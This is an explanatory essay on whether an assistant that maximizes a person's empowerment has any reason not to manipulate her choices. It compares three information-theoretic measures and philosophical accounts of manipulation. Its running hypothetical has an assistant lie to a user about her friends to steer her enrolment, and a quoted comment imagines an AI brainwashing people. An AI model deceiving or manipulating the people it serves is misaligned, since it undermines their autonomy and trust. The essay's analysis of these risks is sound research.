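# Does an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment have any reason not to manipulate their choices?

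## The question and the background it needs

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much a person's actions can influence future states of the world. Some AI researchers propose it as the goal of an assistant. The assistant would try to increase what the person is able to bring about, rather than work out what the person wants and deliver it. A goal like this, which rewards what a person could do regardless of what they want, is a capacity-based objective. But a person may be able to do many things while someone else manipulates which of them they choose.

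Suppose Mara is choosing an evening course. Spanish, pottery, bookkeeping and first aid all have places, and her assistant has set up a button for each that enrols her with one click. She leans towards pottery. Late in the evening, when she is tired and has been saying that she sees too little of her friends, the assistant falsely tells her that two of them have signed up for bookkeeping, and she clicks on bookkeeping. Until she clicked, all four buttons worked, and each would have enrolled her in the course on its label. If the assistant's objective is the number of options open to her, did the lie reduce that number?

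On the face of it, the lie did not reduce her empowerment, because the count of buttons was four both before and after it. Her click used up the choice, but a click on pottery would have done the same. Most people would still say that the assistant wronged her, and would point to how she came to choose. Researchers propose subtler measures than a count of buttons, and checking whether such a lie would leave those unchanged too requires some vocabulary.

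### States, actions and bits

A state is a description of how things stand at one moment, such as "Mara has a place in pottery". An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a machine. An action is something an agent can do in a state. A goal is a condition an agent is trying to make true. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. If Mara, left to herself, would click on pottery seven times in ten and on each of the others one time in ten, that is her policy for this evening.

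The assistant's lie changed Mara's policy but not the facts about the website, such as which click leads to which enrolment. Much of what follows depends on whether a measure is a function of the policy, those facts, or both.

The quantity that connects actions to outcomes is mutual information: how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when you learn another. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose Mara chooses freely and all four courses are equally likely. An observer who has not seen her click needs two yes-or-no questions to pin down where she will end up, and an observer who has seen it needs none. Her click therefore carries 2 bits about the outcome, which is the base-2 logarithm of 4. (Mara's numbers, here and below, are calculations made for this reference.)

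Mutual information can be low even when many outcomes are possible. Suppose that half the time the website ignores Mara's click and picks one of the four courses at random. All four outcomes remain possible, and she still gets the course she clicked on five times in eight, but the mutual information drops from 2 bits to about 0.45. If the website ignored every click, the mutual information would be 0.

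Mutual information also depends on how often the person takes each action. If Mara were certain to click on bookkeeping, an observer would learn nothing from seeing her click, and the mutual information would be 0 even with four working buttons. The original form of empowerment removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information over all ways of choosing the actions, which is known as channel capacity. A later variant, effective empowerment, uses the way the person actually behaves. A lie that changes only Mara's behaviour can therefore change her effective empowerment, but not her empowerment in the original sense.

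### From an agent's own drive to a helper's goal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed empowerment as a drive for an agent's own control, with no assistant involved. They objected that designers of adaptive systems had to write a new utility function, a rule for scoring situations, for every system and task. They looked for something more general in examples from nature and society. A bacterium benefits from seeking sugar, a chimpanzee from seeking status, and a person from seeking money, and in each case having more of it brings more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

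Klyubin and colleagues score a situation by the most information the agent could inject, through a sequence of actions, into what it senses some steps later. The score is 0 when the agent has no control over what it senses. Influence that the agent never perceives does not count. For example, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment. The score also doesn't depend on whether the agent's control is useful. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a creature living in total darkness. Evolution towards higher empowerment would tend to remove its eyes. But if the creature could make a flash that it can see, the same pressure would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing does it any good.

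Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the field, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and without imagining their lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues see in this a general preference for being prepared. They stress that the measure involves no particular task, and that it concerns an agent's ability to *potentially* change its future, which the agent may never use.

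Both features seem harmless as long as the agent maximizes its own empowerment. Someone who keeps her options open will later choose among them using her own judgment. But when a helper maximizes her empowerment, a second party is involved, often one that talks to her all day.

One reason to have an assistant maximize empowerment is that it then doesn't need to work out the person's goal. The usual alternative is a preference-satisfying objective, which rewards an assistant for fulfilling a person's wants or winning the person's approval. Such an assistant commonly has to infer a goal from behaviour, and can infer the wrong one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls several doors. The person is heading for door C, and a robot that guesses goals opens B by mistake. A robot that raises empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A,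 which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

They also ran the comparison in a simulated grid. In one set-up, four heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person, and a helper could move the blocks but did not know the person's goal. A helper that inferred the goal from a list of two candidates succeeded every time when the list included the true goal. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 per cent when every space in the grid was a candidate. It failed when it was mistaken or unsure about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The helper that maximized empowerment succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the other helper inferred the goal correctly.

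This is decent evidence that a helper doesn't need to guess a person's goal. It has no bearing on Mara's case, because the blocks could only obstruct the simulated person's movement. The person moved greedily towards a goal that nothing the helper did could change.

Another reason to maximize empowerment is that a person may have no settled goal to infer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the paper that introduced effective empowerment, points out that people may act poorly by their own standards, may not know their goals, or may change their preferences. It compares the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter rather than prescribing the best outcome. The analogy is apt, but it also shows the problem, because parents have enormous influence over what their children come to want, and we judge parents partly by how they use that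 influence.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay, presents the boldest version of the proposal. It argues that because power is useful for nearly any long-term goal, people with very different values will want much the same things along the way, such as health, wealth and knowledge. On this view, a safe AI only has to empower us and doesn't need to learn a detailed model of human values.

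### Options and the way a person chooses among them

Du and colleagues write that their objective "preserves the person's autonomy and ability to achieve any eventual state". They seem to have in mind a robot that clears a hallway so that a person can walk down it, rather than one that carries the person, and in that sense the claim is fair. But autonomy and ability are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move someone to act are independent and authentic. Mara kept her ability to act, but the assistant created her desire for bookkeeping.

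The distinction that matters most here is between manipulation and coercion. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (*The Morality of Freedom*, p. 377, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) draws the same distinction. Coercion constrains a person's options until only one course makes sense, whereas manipulated people are "not constrained" but directed, without being aware of it, towards ends they may wish to avoid.

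If the assistant had closed the other three courses to Mara, her channel capacity would have dropped from 2 bits to 0, so an assistant that maximizes capacity would have had an obvious reason not to close them. The lie left all four buttons working, so her capacity stayed at 2 bits. If Raz is right, an objective based on capacity can guard well against coercion but poorly against manipulation.

But Raz's sentence fits some tactics better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives the example of a man who makes clear to a woman that he will withdraw his friendship if she does not do as he likes. He has arguably interfered with her options, since she can no longer both refuse him and keep the friend. A measure that describes states in enough detail could detect that. Mara's case is harder because the assistant attached no penalty to pottery.

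Raz's theory sets three conditions for autonomy: the mental capacities for it, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* quotes Raz's statement on page 378 that independence "cannot be reduced to any of the others". On that view, an assistant could perfect Mara's abilities and her range of options and still leave her without autonomy.

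A defender of empowerment can reply that Raz's account says what autonomy consists of, but leaves open what effects manipulation tends to have. Manipulation might also damage a person's abilities or close off later options. For example, a person who has learned to distrust her own judgement may be worse at getting anything done. If manipulation does have such effects, an assistant could avoid it for reasons other than protecting people's independence, much as a shopkeeper can be honest for the sake of trade. How strong those reasons are depends on how empowerment is measured and on the kind of manipulation.

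### Three questions that people run together

*Does the objective register manipulation?* This asks whether the score moves when someone manipulates Mara and nothing else changes.

*Does it reward manipulation?* A score that doesn't change during the trick can rise afterwards because of what the trick brought about. Suppose bookkeeping would qualify Mara for eight jobs and each of the other courses for two, and that she could have any job she qualified for. Bookkeeping then leaves her with 3 bits of choice among jobs, and any other course with 1. An assistant that maximizes her later options gains 2 bits by getting her into bookkeeping, whether it invents the friends or tells her about the jobs. Both are steering, which means influencing what a person chooses or which goals she holds, fairly or unfairly. The calculation doesn't distinguish counsel, which is steering by relevant reasons and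 information, such as telling her about the jobs, from manipulation, such as inventing the friends.

*Does it give a reason against manipulation?* Here, an assistant has a reason against an action only to the extent that its objective scores that action below something else it could do. An objective may register manipulation and still give no reason against it. If the lie reduced Mara's empowerment by half a bit this evening but increased it by 2 bits later, it would score 1.5 bits higher than leaving her to pick pottery. Even an objective that does not reward manipulation may give no reason against it, because if the lie and the truth score the same, an assistant that follows only the score has no reason to prefer the truth.

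These questions are easy to confuse, as an exchange in the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* shows. The essay grants that an AI might use "clever words" to influence people towards greater empowerment. A commenter compares two plans. In one, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday the person gathers more resources than before. The commenter asks how the formula would distinguish the good plan from the bad one. The essay's author replies that an AI more capable than humans would do better to produce the wealth itself than to brainwash anyone into producing it. That may well be true, but it addresses only whether brainwashing is the most effective plan. It leaves open whether the formula takes any account of the brainwashing itself, and what would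 stop the AI if brainwashing were quicker.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) are more cautious about the measures. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, they note that goals are "completely absent" from empowerment. They compare it with goal-attainment power, which scores how many possible goals a person would reach, and how reliably, if the person held each in turn. Because this score covers a list of candidate goals, it does not depend on which goal Mara holds or on who led her to hold it. The researchers do not claim that any of the quantities they study is a safe objective by itself.

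Channel capacity, effective empowerment and goal-attainment power can respond differently to the same lie, so the first step is to establish which capacity an objective measures. The second is to define manipulation in a way that distinguishes the invented friends from the honest remark about jobs. One can then check whether the measure falls when someone manipulates a person, how steering might raise the score, and whether the objective by itself provides reasons against steering. If those reasons are weak, an obvious remedy is to limit the assistant's influence, measured against what the person would have wanted or chosen had the assistant done nothing. Tests of real assistants come last, since a trained system may follow its objective only loosely.

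## Identify which capacity the objective measures

A designer who wants an assistant to maximize a person's empowerment has to choose a formula to measure it. The three candidate formulas differ mainly in their assumptions about how the person acts.

### Channel capacity

The oldest of the three is channel capacity. With one action and one outcome, the formula is:

capacity(s) = max over p of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

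The person is in state s, takes an action A and ends up in a later state S′. H(S′) is the entropy of the later state, an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about where the person will end up. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the action. The difference is the mutual information between A and S′. The letter p stands for a way of assigning probabilities to the actions, and "max" means the highest result over all such assignments. For longer plans, A is a sequence of actions. Klyubin and colleagues took S′ to be what the agent later senses, whereas Du and colleagues use the state of the world.

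Mara reaches her capacity of 2 bits by pressing each of her four buttons a quarter of the time, which makes H(S′) 2 bits and H(S′ | A) 0. Adding a duplicate option, such as a fifth button that also enrols her in pottery, doesn't change her capacity. Pressing all five buttons equally often would give only 1.92 bits, because pottery would come up too often. But capacity is the maximum over all press frequencies, and she would still reach 2 bits by splitting pottery's quarter between its two buttons.

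The probabilities in p are used only to compute the score, not to predict what Mara will do. Du and colleagues call them a "probing" distribution, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximizing distribution as "a device for scoring the state". Channel capacity is therefore calculated as if Mara could press any button with any frequency, whatever she wants or believes.

The capacity also doesn't measure whether the control is useful, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which maximizing it goes badly wrong. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can either make the goals reachable and lock a board of seven switches, or free the switches and block every goal. With the switches free, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With the goals reachable,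 there are only 13 histories (any of four goals at any of three times, or none), or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity therefore frees the switches and blocks every goal. The difference in capacity grows without limit as switches and steps are added.

The example is artificial, but I don't think we should dismiss it, because most environments contain far more things a person could affect than things anyone cares about. Someone who wants a clean room, for instance, doesn't care about the position of each speck of dust in it.

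### Early approximations

Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation in anything larger than a small grid, so the first assistants used substitutes. In AvE, the method of Du and colleagues, the assistant's reward has two parts:

reward = original reward + c × empowerment of the person

The original reward covers matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as a robot's need to avoid collisions. The number c sets the weight of empowerment. To estimate empowerment in the grid with heavy blocks, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In a continuous world almost every end state is distinct, so they instead measured how far the end states spread out, by simulating random actions from the current situation and computing their variance.

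They tested this substitute on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could change the player's inputs but had no information about the site's location. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one whose reward included the spread of final positions. When c was too large, the copilot mostly hovered. Players rated their control over the craft higher with the second copilot, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. The second copilot clearly helped people land, but the evidence that it made them feel more in control is weaker.

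Spread is a rough guide to capacity. Two possible landing spots a kilometre apart have a larger variance than twenty spots within a few metres of each other, although the twenty offer more choice. The substitute also relies on random disturbances being small and equally strong everywhere, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Otherwise a gust of wind would raise the score by spreading out the end states, even though it gives no one more control.

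Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching another agent, the leader, without a simulator for trying out the leader's possible actions. They used three measures of the leader's choice. "Discrete choice" goes back to counting the states that the leader has any chance of reaching within a set number of steps. "Entropic choice" is the entropy of the leader's later state, H(S′) in the notation above, which also accounts for how likely each state is. "Immediate choice", the simplest, is the entropy of the leader's next action. Helpers that maximized these quantities did about as well as helpers trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

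All three are easier to compute than capacity, but they leave out the term H(S′ | A), so they include variation in outcomes that is due to chance rather than the person's actions. For example, on the website that ignores every click and enrols Mara at random, she can still end up in any of four courses. Her discrete choice is therefore 4 and her entropic choice is 2 bits, although her capacity is 0. If every action has only one possible outcome, H(S′ | A) is 0 and leaving it out makes no difference.

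Franzmeyer and colleagues also made a change that matters more for manipulation. They computed choice from the leader's own policy instead of searching over every possible policy. For Mara, who would click on pottery seven times in ten, immediate choice is 1.36 bits. It would be 2 bits if she were equally likely to click on any of the four, so the measure is higher when she is less decided.

### Effective empowerment

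*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* combines the leader's actual policy with mutual information and adds up the result over time:

effective empowerment = average of [ I(A₀; S⁺) + γ I(A₁; S⁺) + γ² I(A₂; S⁺) + … ]

A₀ is the person's action now, A₁ is the next one, and so on. S⁺ is a state picked at random from the future that follows the action, with near states more likely to be picked than distant ones. Each term in the sum measures how much an action reveals about S⁺ to an observer who knows the current state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later terms count for less. If every term were 2 bits before discounting and γ were 0.9, the total would be 20 bits.

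The formula has no "max" because its probabilities come from how the person and the assistant actually behave. If Mara is equally likely to pick each option, her one click contributes 2 bits, and every later term is 0 because she has nothing left to choose. With her real leaning towards pottery, the total is 1.36 bits.

The paper gives two reasons for this change. The practical one is that a system watching a person has samples of what she does, but not of what she might do under a cleverer policy. The more principled one is that the objective should help people reach the states they want to reach, rather than all states. This second reason makes sense as an answer to the board of switches, since a person who never touches the switches gains no effective empowerment from them.

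To train a helper on this objective, the researchers have a neural network learn which future states tend to follow a situation, once with the person's action as an input and once without. The helper earns reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen the team scored 91, compared with 69 when the helper acted at random and 5 when it used AvE. This is good evidence that the method can handle more complicated worlds than AvE can, though no real people took part. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later adapted the method for language models by having the assistant write the predictable parts of a text and leave the rest to the person.

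Effective empowerment is easy to confuse with channel capacity. If two agents are in locked rooms and only one has a key, that agent has more channel capacity even if it chooses to stay. It has more effective empowerment only if there is some chance that it uses the key. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which uses effective empowerment to study bystanders, gives this example but describes the agent with the key as having more effective empowerment even if it chooses to stay.

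Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that someone who pursues a known goal without any randomness generates no mutual information between actions and outcomes, because an observer who knows the goal could have predicted every action. Pursuing a goal well therefore conflicts with producing a lot of mutual information.

What the 1.36 bits in Mara's case measure depends on what the probabilities describe. They might describe her own wavering between courses. Or Mara might know exactly what she wants, and the probabilities might describe the assistant's ignorance of it, or a population in which seven in ten people want pottery. The formula gives the same number in each case. On the first reading, an assistant that helped her make up her mind would lower her score. On the others, the score has more to do with how well her actions carry out goals the assistant doesn't know, which is closer to what most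 people mean by power.

### The theorem about reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also supports its objective with a theorem. The person has a reward function R, which assigns a value to each state and comes from some distribution of possible reward functions. She is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she takes better actions more often without ruling any out. A number β sets how strongly she favours the better ones. Let J be the reward she can expect, averaged over the distribution. Then, if γ is close enough to 1,

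√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × J

where e is about 2.718. Turned round, her average reward is at least e/β times the square root of her effective empowerment. If her empowerment quadruples, this floor doubles. The theorem guarantees only the floor, so her reward can still fall while her empowerment rises, provided that it stays above the floor.

The result needs two assumptions:

- *Skill coverage.* The possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the ways of distributing value among states, so that no state is more desirable than another on average.
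- *Ergodicity.* Under some combination of policies, every state has a positive chance of coming up in the long run.

The proof runs roughly as follows. Under the second assumption, the distant future does not depend on where the person started, and an observer can learn about that future from her current actions only through R, the reward that keeps driving her behaviour. Her actions therefore cannot give more information about the distant future than they give about R. They can give much information about R only if R strongly affects what she does, which requires some actions to bring her noticeably more reward than others.

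Neither assumption fits Mara well. People want some states far more often than others, and if she cannot undo an enrolment, her click permanently affects what happens later. Both assumptions are common simplifications, and something like the theorem might hold without them, but the paper states that the argument needs a correction term for other distributions of reward.

A more serious difficulty arises if the assistant can change the reward. The theorem keeps R fixed and uses it both to determine Mara's choice and to score the result. Suppose that the course she wants is worth 1 to her and the others 0, and that the assistant talks her out of pottery and into bookkeeping. She enrols in bookkeeping and gets a reward of 1 by her new standard, but 0 by her earlier one. Applied after the conversation, the theorem guarantees a minimum only for the reward measured by her new standard. If the assistant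 talks everyone into wanting bookkeeping, skill coverage fails and the theorem no longer applies.

Mara may have wanted company all along, in which case the lie about the invented friends changed her beliefs about which course would provide it, but not her reward. In the theorem, the person's choices follow the reward that each action actually leads to, so she never acts on a false belief about consequences, and the model doesn't cover this kind of lie.

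The theorem is therefore a reason to think that empowerment serves people's wants when the assistant cannot affect those wants or the beliefs that guide them, as with a robot that only moves blocks.

### Goal-attainment power

The third measure brings goals back in without asking which goal the person has. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, represent a goal g as a set of states, those in which the person would count it as attained. For each goal they define a capability C:

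- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in state s
- C(s, g) = 0 if the interaction has ended without the goal
- C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, otherwise

C is thus the chance that the person reaches the goal, discounted for delay. If she is sure to reach it in two steps and γ is 0.9, C is 0.81. The measure then combines all the goals on a list:

W(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(s, g)^ζ

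(W is the letter from an earlier version of the proposal. The 2026 paper writes I, which would clash with mutual information here.)

The exponent ζ (zeta) expresses a preference for reliability. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different outcomes, for four possible outcomes in all. With ζ = 1, both people have 1 bit of power, because 1 + 1 and 4 × ½ both equal 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has 0, because 4 × ¼ = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

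Their axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. Their suggested value is 2, on grounds of symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits. Someone who faces k equally likely outcomes and can influence none of them has (1 − ζ) × log₂ k bits, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. For Mara, that means 2 bits if the website works and −2 bits if her clicks have no effect. I don't find the symmetry argument compelling, because I see no strong reason why having no influence over the outcome should be exactly as bad as having full control is good.

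#### A policy for each goal

To compute C, the assistant needs a model of how the person would behave. Heitzig and Potham use a goal-conditioned policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation if the person held a particular goal. The assistant supposes in turn that Mara wants Spanish, pottery, bookkeeping or first aid, and works out how likely she would be to achieve that goal. It never estimates which one she wants. Heitzig and Potham avoid such estimates because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't determine what the goals are. Mara's leaning towards pottery therefore has no effect on W.

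The model can include her mistakes, which channel capacity cannot do. In the 2025 version, it mixes habit with imperfect deliberation. In one result from the 2026 paper, an assistant decides how many options to offer a Boltzmann-rational person who wants one of them. Adding options increases the number of goals she could attain but makes her more likely to choose wrongly. Her goal-attainment power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. At those values, she would pick the option she wants 71 per cent of the time from four and 28 per cent of the time from twenty. Her goal-attainment power is 1.02 bits with four options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty, whereas channel capacity rises from 2 bits with four to 4.32 with twenty.

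The drawback of this sensitivity is that the score describes a model of Mara, and applies to the real Mara only as far as the model is accurate. An assistant that overestimated her judgement would also overestimate her power.

The score also depends on the list of goals. If the list contains only the four courses and Mara clicks on whichever she wants, then without discounting each C is 1 and W is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. But Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to some goal, so staying on the enrolment page would count as a fifth goal, already attained, and W would be 2.32 bits. They drop this requirement when they compare their measure with channel capacity, and the base case here drops it too. They also acknowledge that a list can distort the measure by dividing some goals into many more variants than others.

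#### From one person's power to the assistant's objective

W describes one person at one moment. Heitzig and Potham's assistant deals with many people over a long time, so they combine the values in two further steps. The first is across people:

P(s) = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξW)

The number ξ (xi) sets how heavily the assistant's objective penalizes inequality. In these examples, ξ = 1. With one person, P equals W. With two people who have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one has 1 bit and the other 3, the total is unchanged but P falls to 0.68. If both have 1 bit, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to 0, so the objective strongly protects a person's last yes-or-no choice.

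The second step runs over time and uncertainty:

L(s) = −log₂ of the average over possible futures of [ the sum over moments u of δ^u × 2^(−ηP) ]^ρ

The assistant tries to increase L. In the formula, u is the number of steps from now, and P is power at step u. The discount factor δ gives later steps less weight. Because P appears in a negative exponent, steps with low power count heavily, and a larger η (eta) makes them count even more. The exponent ρ (rho) adds a penalty for uncertainty about outcomes.

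The assistant maximizes L "softly", meaning that it is more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher L but isn't certain to choose the one that looks best. Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for not maximizing fully. The assistant's model may be wrong, and the metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which full maximization could push into an undesirable state.

Two features of this structure bear on manipulation. The assistant counts Mara's power at all future times, so it can accept less power for her tonight in return for more next year. Effective empowerment also allows this trade, because it is a sum over time. A state can also include a record of the assistant's past actions, so the model of Mara can account for her reactions to earlier conversations, such as no longer trusting what the assistant tells her. Whether it does depends on who builds the model and how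 much detail they include.

### The three measures on the same four courses

The three measures agree when the person has an even choice among four courses and the website works, but they can disagree in other cases. Heitzig and Potham prove that when ζ = 1 and a fully rational person's possible goals are the possible outcomes, goal-attainment power is never lower than channel capacity, but it can be much higher. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated 50-state environments. They ranked the states by capacity and by a score that rises with goal-attainment power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. Every outcome in those environments was also a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, which could have made the rankings differ more.

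The table gives values in bits for Mara's single choice, without discounting. For goal-attainment power, ζ is 2, the goals are the four courses, and she clicks the course she wants.

| | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the measure holds fixed about her choosing | Nothing | Her actual policy | Her policy given each goal |
| Website works, she picks evenly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
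| Website works, she picks pottery seven times in ten | 2 | 1.36 | 2 |
| Website ignores half her clicks, she picks evenly | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Website ignores every click | 0 | 0 | −2 |

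## Decide what counts as manipulation

Channel capacity, effective empowerment and goal-attainment power each measure what Mara can bring about. Before checking whether any of them falls when someone manipulates her, we need to decide which influences count as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that. Almost everyone would count the invented friends. Harder cases include a guilt trip that she sees through, true facts picked to make one option look good, and honest advice from an assistant that would have lied if lying had worked better.

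The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation separates the question of what manipulation is from when and why it is wrong. For now, we need to answer only the first question. Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" wouldn't help, because we would have to settle which influences are wrongful before we could check a measure against them. Like the entry, we will consider ordinary manipulation, which people practise on friends and customers every day, and not the wholesale reprogramming of minds that philosophers imagine when they write about free will.

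The main accounts of manipulation differ on whether the fault lies in how the influence works, in the influencer's aim, or in the effect on the person.

### Bypassed or subverted reasoning

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes the dominant view of manipulation, which is that a manipulator bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. These are her abilities to revise her beliefs logically, weigh options against her own values, take in new information and act on her judgement. The view fits extreme cases well, such as a dean who has psychologists brainwash an academic into working harder. It would also fit subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as people imagine.

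Strictly speaking, though, little in ordinary life bypasses a person's reasoning. Gorin imagines a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The politician plausibly manipulates them, but he relies on their ability to reason from "he is one of us" to "we should vote for him". The lie about Mara's friends also relied on her reasoning, since she drew a sensible conclusion from what the assistant told her.

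Defenders of the view can still appeal to subversion, which Gorin reads in several ways. On one reading, the manipulator stirs up a state of mind that interferes with clear thinking, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. But a manipulator can also exploit an existing flaw in someone's thinking, without frightening or confusing them first. In another of Gorin's examples, a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to turn down a scarce treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, instead of telling her that 90 per cent do, and she decides it is too risky.

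A broader reading covers the doctor. On this reading, subverting someone's reasoning means preventing it from serving its function, which is to help her achieve her own ends. Gorin's counterexample is James, who stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. James looks for the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques. After reflecting, Jacques accepts them and takes his own life, having reasoned perfectly well by his own standards.

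One can reply that reasoning is also meant to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, and that Jacques had no good reason to die. That seems right about Jacques, but it makes the test hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and that an account of this kind has to say which ones matter. This is a worse problem for an assistant that maximizes capacity, because its appeal was that it would not have to work out what Mara has reason to choose.

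### Hidden influence that exploits a weakness

One can ask whether a person can notice the influence, instead of how well she reasons. Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert, in their sense, if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. In an earlier paper, *Online Manipulation* (2018), they describe manipulation as the covert subversion of a person's decision-making power.

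Mara's assistant fits this account closely because it exploited her tiredness and her wish for company. Its lie would have failed if she had known what it was doing.

Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022), a survey of the field, cites the philosopher Anne Barnhill's observation that we can know that someone is making us feel guilty, and still feel guilty and act on it. Nagging is just as open, since a teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone hides neither the pestering nor the reason for it.

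Defenders of the hidden-influence account can classify guilt trips as mild coercion. They can also require only that the influencer *tries* to stay hidden, whether or not the attempt succeeds, but the teenager doesn't try to hide anything. Jongepier and Klenk also suggest that someone may know in a detached way that an app is manipulating her but lose sight of this while she is absorbed in using it. That probably describes a lot of time spent online, but it uses the word "hidden" very loosely. Hiding an influence often helps it work, but that doesn't make hiding part of the definition of manipulation. A designer still has reason to be suspicious of any message that would fail if Mara knew why the assistant had sent it.

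### Pressure short of coercion

If nagging and guilt trips are manipulation, perhaps the pressure they exert makes them so. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry quotes an early account by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced the drug is needed, but takes it to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward but far from impossible. On this account, a manipulator makes it harder to refuse, but not as hard as a coercer would.

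The invented friends are an obvious counterexample, because the assistant put no pressure on Mara. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate someone. The simplest fix is to join the accounts with an "or". In one of the earliest analyses, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Such a definition gets more cases right, but it doesn't explain why deception and pressure both count as manipulation.

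Some philosophers think nothing deeper unites them. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book that the entry discusses, treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Influences count as manipulation to the extent that they share features such as exploiting vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects on the person, with no sharp line where manipulation begins. That may be how people use the word, but it complicates training a machine to avoid manipulation, since somebody would have to decide how much of each feature is too much.

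### Trickery, and whose ideals count

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation by the influencer's aim. He compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. An influencer acts manipulatively when trying to move someone's levers away from what the *influencer* believes are the ideal settings for that person. Other philosophers call this the trickery account.

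Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Lies are therefore manipulative, as are red herrings, large amounts of irrelevant information and deliberate silence about something that matters, such as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations go on salaries and other overheads. Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do. Noggle repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he ended up lecturing from the hallway.

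Emotions should be appropriate to the facts and draw attention to what is important. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so he isn't deceiving her, but he is trying to get her to give his wishes more weight than they should have tonight.

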